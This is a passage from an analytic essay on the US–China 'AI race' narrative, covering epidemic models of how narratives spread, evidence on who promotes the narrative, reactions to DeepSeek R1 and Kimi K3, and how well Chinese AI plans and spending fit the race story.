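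How strongly a group responded to the news did not determine how readily the topic spread from person to person. On the day the story broke in the general press, activists for AI and activists against it both began posting at about 110 times their usual rate. When the discussion peaked, by the model's estimate, one active poster would draw in 1.8 others among the activists for AI and 1.1 among those against. Discussion among the activists for AI also peaked more than a day later. Among geneticists the estimate was 0.7, too low for the topic to spread by itself, so their posts were mostly a direct response to the news.

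These results need some caution. A post that names DeepSeek may be about prices or how to install the app, so the study measures attention to a topic. The model also allows outside influence to surge for only 24 hours. If a user reacted to the next day's headlines, the model would count that as spread through the network. The model doesn't let recovered users return, so it overstated the number of participants in one group by a factor of 2.4. Huynh and colleagues suggest a SIRS model may be needed.

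A SIRS model with repeated outside shocks is the most plausible choice for race narratives. Older stories have spread this way. Shiller plots the phrase "stock market crash" in newspapers and finds two sharp peaks, in 1929 and 1987, each following a record fall in share prices. "Great Depression" appeared far more often in 2009 than in the 1930s, partly because people in the 1930s hadn't yet settled on the name. People still remembered the Depression, and a new crisis gave them a reason to talk about it again. Similarly, an official who hasn't mentioned the AI race for a year still knows the story and could bring it up again after a new event.

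Adding a group of sceptics is also useful. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) favours a model called SEIZ, which adds people who have heard a story but are undecided, and people who have heard it and decided not to spread it. Race narratives have many critics in the second group, and a keyword count would count some of them as infectives.

Each addition makes the model more realistic but harder to test. A researcher who is free to add a burst of any size on any date can fit almost any curve.

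### The Laffer curve

Shiller's main illustration of a narrative epidemic is the Laffer curve. A government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0%, and none at 100%, because nobody would work. Revenue must peak at some rate in between, and above that rate a tax cut would raise revenue. Economists had long known that high taxes can discourage work, but the curve became famous only in 1978, after the journalist Jude Wanniski described the economist Arthur Laffer drawing it on a napkin at a 1974 steak dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. Laffer later said he could not remember doing it.

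The share of newspaper articles containing "Laffer curve" rose from 1977 to a peak in 1981, then declined for many years, with a slight upturn after 2000. In books, the phrase peaked around 1983 and declined more slowly. Shiller notes that both series resemble the hump-shaped curve from the SIR model, but he compares them by eye and doesn't estimate c or r. Use of "Rubik's Cube" rose and fell in a similar way at about the same time, so we can infer little from the shape alone about how either one spread.

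A rival explanation is what economists call a common shock, an event that many people respond to separately. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 on a promise to cut taxes, and the top rates fell over the following years. Journalists had good reason to explain the Laffer curve in 1981 even if none of them had picked up the idea from another.

Contagion starts slowly and speeds up as more people repeat the story, while the response to a single announcement is fastest at the beginning, so in principle the two can be distinguished. But news about taxes, or about Chinese AI, rarely arrives all at once. A run of speeches, bills and product launches that builds up and then tails off will produce the same hump-shaped curve as contagion, even if people don't persuade each other.

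Surveys can be ambiguous in the same way. After the stock market crash of October 1987, Shiller asked investors when they had heard about it. He found that 97% had heard the same day, most of them by midday. He takes this as a sign of word of mouth, since the morning papers had come too early and the evening news too late. But investors could also have heard from the radio or brokers' screens.

Some researchers have estimated the constants from data. Christian Bauckhage, whose 2011 work Shiller cites, found that the SIRS model fitted searches for internet jokes such as "O RLY?", a picture of a puzzled-looking owl. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) mentions an SIR-style model fitted in 2006 to the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings used to calculate how particles interact, among theoretical physicists. A race narrative is harder to model than the owl joke because outside events,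 such as the release of each new Chinese model, keep giving people fresh reasons to mention it.

### Contagion between companies

*The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (2024), by the economists Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry, is one of the most thorough attempts to separate contagion from common shocks. Flynn and Sastry collected the annual reports (10-Ks) that American listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gave them about 101,000 company-year observations from 1995 to 2018. They repeated much of the analysis on earnings calls from 2002 to 2014.

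For their main measure, they counted positive and negative words from a dictionary made for financial texts, and labelled a company optimistic in a given year if its balance of positive over negative words was above the median for the whole sample. To measure more specific narratives, they looked for the 100 words most typical of each of nine recurring stories that Shiller had described in a book, including the fear that automation and AI will replace almost all jobs. They took another 100 themes from a topic model.

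Flynn and Sastry treat narratives as beliefs about the economy that spread, and argue that these beliefs need not have a causal structure. Their definition is looser than one that requires a causal story about winning and losing, so their main results concern tone.

In a year when a company's tone was optimistic, its workforce grew about 3.6 percentage points faster than that of a comparable pessimistic company. The optimistic companies went on to have lower stock returns and falling profitability, and their managers' sales forecasts tended to be too high. This suggests that the managers were not simply anticipating good times.

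To estimate contagion, Flynn and Sastry asked what predicts whether a company will be optimistic this year. Their result can be written as:

chance of optimism = 0.21 × (1 if the company was optimistic last year, otherwise 0) + 0.29 × (share of all companies that were optimistic last year) + 0.80 × (last year's economic growth) + a constant for each company

The second term measures contagion. If the share of optimistic companies rises by 10 percentage points, any one company becomes about 2.9 points more likely to be optimistic the following year. The third term is called association, where people take up a story because events seem to support it. A similar calculation for race narratives would have to include Chinese progress in AI in the third term, because leaving it out would make the story look more contagious than it is.

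Companies in one economy read the same news, so a common shock could still explain the 0.29 estimate. When Flynn and Sastry controlled for economic growth for the two years before and after, the estimate rose to 0.34. When they also controlled for growth in each company's industry, it fell to 0.24, with a margin of error that included zero. Comparing industries within the same year, which removes anything that affected all companies equally, gave a more precise estimate of 0.28, or 0.24 after controlling for industry growth.

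They also examined changes in tone specific to individual companies, such as those after a chief executive died, fell ill or chose to retire. Optimism spread from these companies to others in their industry too, though the estimates were noisier. This check matters most for AI because a new technology can excite a whole industry long before it appears in growth figures, and controlling for growth would not account for that excitement.

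Flynn and Sastry then put their estimates into a model of the whole economy. They calculate that declining optimism accounts for 32% of the fall in output in the recession of the early 2000s and 18% of the fall in the Great Recession of 2007–09. Over the whole period, swings in optimism account for 19% of the variance of output around its trend.

The two recession figures don't depend on contagion. Flynn and Sastry took the measured path of optimism as given, applied its effect on hiring, and roughly doubled the result to account for the demand that one company's expansion creates for others' products. This multiplier comes from assumptions about the economy, and a smaller one would give smaller percentages.

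The 19% depends on how optimism persists and spreads. If the model keeps random shifts in optimism but nothing carries over from one year to the next, the figure drops to 4%. With the carry-over but no random shifts, it is 5%. The carry-over includes each company's attachment to its own earlier view and its response to growth, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contagion.

Unlike in SIR, nobody in this model becomes immune, and a story can take over permanently. This can happen when three weights add up to more than 1: the weight companies give their own past views, the weight they give other companies' views, and a smaller weight for the feedback in which optimism raises output and higher output increases optimism. For general optimism the sum is about 0.56, so the mood always drifts back towards the middle. For many narrower stories, the sum was close to or above 1. When it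 is above 1, whether a story takes over or vanishes depends on how many companies believe it at the start.

In an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (2025), the two economists add that narratives about new technologies are among the volatile ones. When one company talks up the transformative power of AI, others seem to follow, and large companies have an outsized influence. But this is enthusiasm for AI, which a company can have without believing it is in a race. Nobody seems to have run the same calculation on race narratives.

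### Constants known only afterwards

The SIR model is often more useful for describing how a story spread than for predicting whether one will. Shiller compares the problem to guessing whether a film will be a hit, and quotes a former head of the Motion Picture Association of America who insisted that nobody can tell before it opens. Researchers estimate the contagion rate c and the recovery rate r from the curve after the story has spread. Saying that the story spread because its contagion rate was high is then circular, unless the rate comes from separate evidence, such as an experiment on which wordings people pass on.

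Even with a complete curve, the separate constants can be hard to estimate. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted a related model to each run of a simulated evacuation in which AI agents alarmed one another. The ratio of the model's two rates was fairly stable across runs, but the rates themselves were not. Newspaper counts add another difficulty because nobody knows how many people were initially susceptible.

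Early in an epidemic, even the ratio cannot be estimated. Two stories could each start with one teller among 100 people and gain tellers at about 10% per period at first. For one, c is 0.00636 and r is 0.53, so tellers convince people quickly but stop after about two periods. For the other, c is 0.00135 and r is 0.034, so tellers convince people slowly but continue for about 30 periods. The first story reaches about 35 people and the second about 98, but nobody watching the first few periods could tell them apart.

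## Who promotes the race narrative and what revives it

In epidemic models, a story reaches more people if many people tell it at the start, and outside events can revive it after it fades. The people who first promoted the race narrative were mostly American technology executives, defence contractors and officials. Since 2025, the events that revive it have mostly been releases of strong Chinese AI models.

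*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the fullest history of who has promoted the race narrative. Liu tells much of the same history in Transformer, an AI publication that Hashim edits. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This conclusion covers only the winner-take-all version of the narrative. Chinese and American companies can compete hard to sell AI without either government seeking permanent dominance.

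Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and was known until recently as Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded the RAND Corporation and CSET, the Georgetown centre that counted competition frames in the news. Transformer lists both among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Yi-Ling Liu discloses the funding. The article's criticism of the foundation's grantees is easier to trust because it goes against the funder's interest. Its criticism of companies that fight safety rules fits the funder's concerns, so it deserves a little more caution.

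### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

In the same year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to keep up. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that the claim was a "sales pitch". The report appeared nine years after the meeting, and only one person is cited on Altman's motive,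 but the agencies were best placed to check whether the programme existed.

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg used the narrative to argue against regulation when he testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that the United States would fall behind them if it restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition. That October, *Wired* published an article headlined "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All".

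Defence companies promoted the race narrative on military grounds. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The timing doesn't show that the warnings won the contracts, since the Pentagon might have bought the same software anyway.

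The narrative gained official standing in 2021 with the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote. They recommended:

- more federal money for AI research
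- a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending
- closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies
- tighter export controls on the equipment for making chips

People from the commission also went into government. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, worked there before he joined the Biden White House. *WIRED* traced the key work on the October 2022 chip controls to him and a few colleagues.

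Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most promoters of the race narrative warned about weapons, spending or market share. Afterward, many people in Washington took up the winner-take-all version and expected AGI to come soon and suddenly. Two essays from 2024 spread this view widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for about a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy capacity to beat China. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead and stay there.

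That year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also revived the Manhattan Project comparison, this time for an American AI program rather than a Chinese one. The Washington Times (2025) reported that such a program was the commission's top recommendation.

By 2025, politicians in both parties were promoting the race narrative. In his farewell address, Joe Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". Altman, who testified at the hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* collects these remarks. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in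 every proposal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says the race narrative has gone from a sporadic talking point to an increasingly institutional position.

### One story, many policies

The promoters agree that America must win, but they use that claim to argue for different policies. Each policy tends to suit the business of whoever proposes it.

| Promoter | What winning requires | What the promoter stands to gain |
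|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| Meta and a group it funds | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition, and no patchwork of state laws | Lighter regulation |
| Nvidia | Freedom to sell American chips abroad | Chip sales |
| OpenAI | More data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Infrastructure, customers and training data |
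| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chips for China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Aschenbrenner | A vast build-out of computing and energy | Returns for the investment fund he launched soon after the essay |

Promoters of the race narrative disagree most sharply about selling chips to China. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, who became the White House's lead adviser on AI in 2025, largely sides with Nvidia. He has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to build its own.

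Commercial interest explains part of this split, but the two camps also define winning differently, so both can sincerely say "we must win the AI race". If AGI is close and the winner takes everything, selling chips to the runner-up is reckless. If AI is more like an operating system, a country wins when everyone else depends on its products, and refusing to sell sends customers to competitors. Sacks defines winning in this second way, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". His colleague Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

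More of the companies support lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute finds that they use the race to argue against antitrust enforcement and privacy rules, and in 2024 they used it to argue against California's safety bill, SB 1047. In 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

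### Telling interest from belief

People who profit from the race narrative may also believe it. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies or invest in them, so their financial interest can result from their belief as easily as cause it. We therefore can't infer much about what Wang thought from the fact that his company sold services to the Pentagon.

Changes in a speaker's story are better evidence about sincerity. Zuckerberg jogged in Tiananmen Square two years before he warned the Senate about China, and Transformer describes the jog as a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China, but he was also speaking to a different audience. OpenAI's submission raises a similar doubt because it uses fear of China to justify every item on its list, even copyright, which a company that sincerely feared China would probably not need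 to do.

Evidence of sincerity is strongest when speakers ask for something that would hurt their own interests. Amodei's support for chip controls doesn't meet this standard, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and Anthropic sells no chips. His call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down comes closer, because Anthropic makes its money by releasing better models. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Public agreement is weak evidence of sincerity until a company holds back a model.

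Aschenbrenner's investment fund manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, the things his essay said America needed. He presumably believes his forecast, since he is betting on it, but the fund also does better if his readers believe it and spend accordingly.

Some of the most influential promoters had no product to sell, so sincere fear is the more natural explanation for their views. Matheny came to the subject through research on human extinction, and the foundation that funded RAND and CSET gives money to reduce catastrophic risks. Officials in the Biden administration also seem to have believed what they said. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". The officials admitted to worries about ethics, jobs and misinformation but were, in a passage quoted in *The three main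 doctrines on the future of AI*, "unusually blunt in private" that keeping China from reaching advanced AI first mattered most. These background remarks are better evidence of belief than a speech, though officials who brief reporters this way still expect to see their views in print.

The Trump administration's actions are harder to reconcile with the winner-take-all version. Rendall and colleagues note that it repeatedly loosened the chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced. Those sales make sense for someone like Sacks, who wants market share, but anyone who expected AGI to bring permanent dominance would struggle to defend them.

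Lawmakers have difficulty checking the race narrative, whatever its promoters' motives. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby with earlier groups that had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* finds that the 21 people who testified at the Senate's six AI oversight hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. There is also no agreed way to measure who is ahead. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) contrasts the AI race with the atomic bomb and the moon landing, which were goals that anyone could understand, and notes that experts can't say with confidence which of two models is smarter.

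### The promoters' best case

The case for the narrative doesn't depend on its promoters' motives. China's government announced that it meant to lead the world in AI, and in October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Wang argues that the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Amodei warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. If that is even fairly likely, waiting for proof of China's intentions would be a mistake, because it might come too late to act on.

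Amodei also explains what the winner should do with its lead, which most slogans leave out. Under his "entente strategy", an idea he credits to a RAND draft, allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a military made superior by AI. Supporters see winning this way as a route to a freer world, but a reader in Beijing could equally see a plan to change China's government, and so a reason to race.

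Evidence about China's present policy weakens Aschenbrenner's argument less than critics sometimes assume. He writes that "the free world's very survival is at stake", but he warned that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, which implies that in 2024 it had not yet done so. Showing that Beijing is not racing today therefore doesn't refute him, though this also makes his view hard to disprove. His forecast could also help bring about what it predicts, since, as Rendall and colleagues note, China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

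### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The model matched much of what the leading American companies offered. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that convinced many Americans they were falling behind.

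R1 amplified a campaign that was already running. Wang's newspaper advertisement about the "AI War" appeared the day after the release, six days before the market fell. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, so R1 can hardly have been his reason. Sacks nonetheless cited R1 soon afterwards as evidence that Trump "was right to rescind" the order.

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Shuxian Liu (a different writer from Yi-Ling Liu) and David Gray Widder studied how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after the release. They compared American government documents, Chinese state media, Reddit posts, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia designed to sell in China under the export controls. Liu and Widder report that each set of texts mostly gave this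 chip a different meaning.

American officials saw gaps in the chip export controls, while Chinese state media said the controls had failed. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate on their own.

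People online were less interested in who was winning. Reddit users mostly discussed what the chip meant for Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. That dependence is hard to reconcile with the official accounts on both sides, because it suggests that the US blockade has not entirely failed and that China still has some way to go before it overtakes the United States.

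Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race and physical things such as chips and data centres reinforce each other, in a loop they call "discursive-material articulation". For chips, it works like this:

1. American officials say that China may overtake the United States, and they restrict chip sales.
2. Nvidia makes a weaker chip that complies with the rules.
3. A Chinese company does well with the weaker chip.
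4. Officials treat that success as proof of the danger and call for tighter restrictions.

Spending can reinforce the belief behind it in the same way. Investors and officials believe that more computing power brings more capable AI, so companies build data centres. People then cite the data centres as evidence that the belief was right, though they show only that somebody was willing to pay for them. DeepSeek's R1 seemed to contradict the belief, because it performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals had used. American officials still concluded that the country needed energy and data centres even faster.

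This is suggestive, but the officials' conclusion also has an ordinary economic defence. If AI becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total demand for computing rises. Reading R1 as a reason to build is then a forecast, and doesn't need a self-sustaining narrative to explain it. The loop also isn't automatic. At step 4, Xinhua concluded from the same success that controls were futile, and Nvidia's supporters in Washington could do the same. A fair test would be to ask officials in advance which Chinese result would make them want fewer controls. If neither a strong model nor a weak one would, the loop describes their reasoning well.

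The study covers only R1, a model famous for the reaction it provoked. People who post on Reddit and Zhihu aren't typical of their countries, and investors may post more on Reddit than people worried about national security do. The comparison is good evidence that the race was only one of several ways people understood R1, but it can't show how many Americans or Chinese held each view.

### Kimi K3 and after

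After R1, journalists had a phrase for later Chinese successes, the "DeepSeek moment". In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on several measures and prompted talk of another such moment, as The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) describes. The company's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, drew more attention. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites) and cost roughly 40% less.

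Race language returned as soon as Kimi K3's benchmark results came out. GlobalData, an analytics company that tracks social media commentary, found that technology influencers mostly responded with concern about American leadership. Several spoke of an "AI Sputnik moment", according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the evidence, since K3 ranked third on one broad index of models and OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems.

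Markets reacted less to Kimi K3 than they had to R1. The Nasdaq index fell 1.4% the next day, and MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes K3 as adding to a sell-off in technology shares already under way. Gordon (2026) hedged the comparison in the headline, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. A second such surprise should move prices less, because investors had already learned from R1 that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier.

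People drew even more varied lessons from K3. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race", and Axios judged that it strengthened his case against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) said it showed the limits of chip controls and gave reason to question the scale of American spending. Others thought K3 relied on American technology, because Anthropic had accused Moonshot of training its models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. DW reported that Trump threatened to block Americans' access to Chinese models.

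K3 posed a new threat to American companies' prices at home because it was due to become an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. If he is right, the lobbying is evidence that they believed the competition was real, but that it was the kind any company has with a cheaper rival.

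K3 revived the race narrative, but its earlier promoters no longer backed it. In September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and he attributed such warnings to unnamed "negative forces". The narrative that executives had spent years promoting in Washington was now being used against them.

A version of the story has also appeared among Chinese engineers. In the same month Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about why he keeps improving AI that will probably soon do his job better than he can. He argued that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He added that he especially did not want Anthropic, whose chief executive warned Americans about China, to control the most advanced AI. The post spread widely, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*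 (Zhang, 2026). It is one man's opinion, and the race he describes is mainly between companies, but his argument has the same logic as the inevitability version.

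## How well the narrative fits the record

If a government acts on a real rivalry, its decision isn't evidence that a narrative influenced it. So it helps to know how accurate race narratives are before asking what they caused. The winner-take-all version depends on three factual claims: the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI first, the contest is close, and whoever gets there first will stay ahead. The evidence for each claim is quite different, so someone can reasonably accept one and reject the others.

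### The commission's evidence

The most official American claim that China is racing came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The commission's report gives little reason to believe him. Its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always to recommend that the United States race for it. The commissioners cite no evidence that China is racing for AGI. They do document China's wish to lead the world in AI and its efforts to build an industry that can withstand American restrictions.

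The report also contains basic errors. It refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are very different standards, so the definition doesn't make clear when a programme would have succeeded.

A commission calling for a crash programme would normally publish its best evidence, so its failure to publish any suggests that it had little. Helberg may still have been right about China, and the commissioners may have heard things in private that they couldn't print.

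Critics compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four and the Americans dozens. The comparison fairly describes how such alarms start, but a rival's intentions are much harder to measure than the size of its missile force.

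### What Beijing's plans aim for

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set a target of 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion at the time, for the size of its AI industry. In 2024 the data company Statista forecast that the industry would reach about that size by 2030. A revenue target fits an industrial policy better than a plan to build a machine that could disarm every rival.

Beijing's most detailed AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, mainly promotes the use of AI. It aims to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the policy's text.

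The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, is harder to interpret. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. Something like AGI comes up once, when the planners promise to encourage AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI", according to Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*.

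Even that phrase may not mean what an American reader would expect. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the Stanford forum, explains that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, meaning a tool with many uses, while American definitions usually stress human-like intelligence. She also notes that the term appears in the five-year plan but not in the one-year plan, the government's work report for 2026. Still, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) treats the phrase as a reference to AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to contain one.

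The most informative passage may be the one on computing, in which the planners promise "feasibility studies" for ultra-large computing clusters. A state project to build AGI would need to concentrate computing power, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. A government that thought it was in an urgent race to build AGI would probably have started building such clusters. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist at Trivium China, reads the computing policy as largely an attempt to get more out of existing hardware, after local governments rushed to build data centres that often had too little demand.

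But the plan does use the language of rivalry. Chorzempa quotes the aim of winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", and a military metaphor about storming "heavily fortified positions". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields. Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) nonetheless calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

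These readings conflict less than they seem to. Beijing clearly sees itself as competing with the United States in technology, but its plans aim mostly for an economy that uses AI everywhere and doesn't depend on foreign chips. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the plan puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. But Chinese leaders still see AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*.

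In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that companies have already made public. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

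Rendall and colleagues had argued that the AI contest lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The draft is only a small step towards such controls. A government that believed it was guarding a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let companies publish the technology.

### What Chinese companies aim for and spend

Chinese companies' stated aims fit the race narrative better than the Chinese government's do. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI.

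During 2026 several Chinese developers also began talking about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described them as trying to close the gap with Anthropic. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a report, *The Last AI Built by Humans* (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), called self-improvement a critical path to AGI (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). Tang also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

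Others in China doubt the dominant view in Silicon Valley that larger models trained with more computing power will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

Chinese companies also spend far less. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is crude, because Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba. But American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and no Chinese developer appears to be close to that. Kyle Chan's Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", which Transformer lists as efficiency, adoption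 and the use of AI in physical products.

Spending is better evidence of how fast a company can go than of how fast it wants to go. Chinese companies have less capital and have trouble buying the best chips, so some might spend like OpenAI if they could. State money isn't trivial. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment, as much as the 2017 plan's target for the whole industry in 2030.

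### The military contest

The arms-race version fits the record better than the winner-take-all version, and it can be true without AGI. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that China's Five-Year Plan prioritises the military's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems.

American forces already rely on AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In an earlier test, a 20-person targeting cell using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Generals therefore have reason to worry about fighting an opponent with such a system, even without claims about superintelligence.

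In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo objects that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. That may be accurate, but a civilian company's model can still be put to military use. The US military's Maven system ran partly on Claude, which Anthropic, also a civilian company, had developed as a general-purpose assistant.

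### How far behind the Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months.

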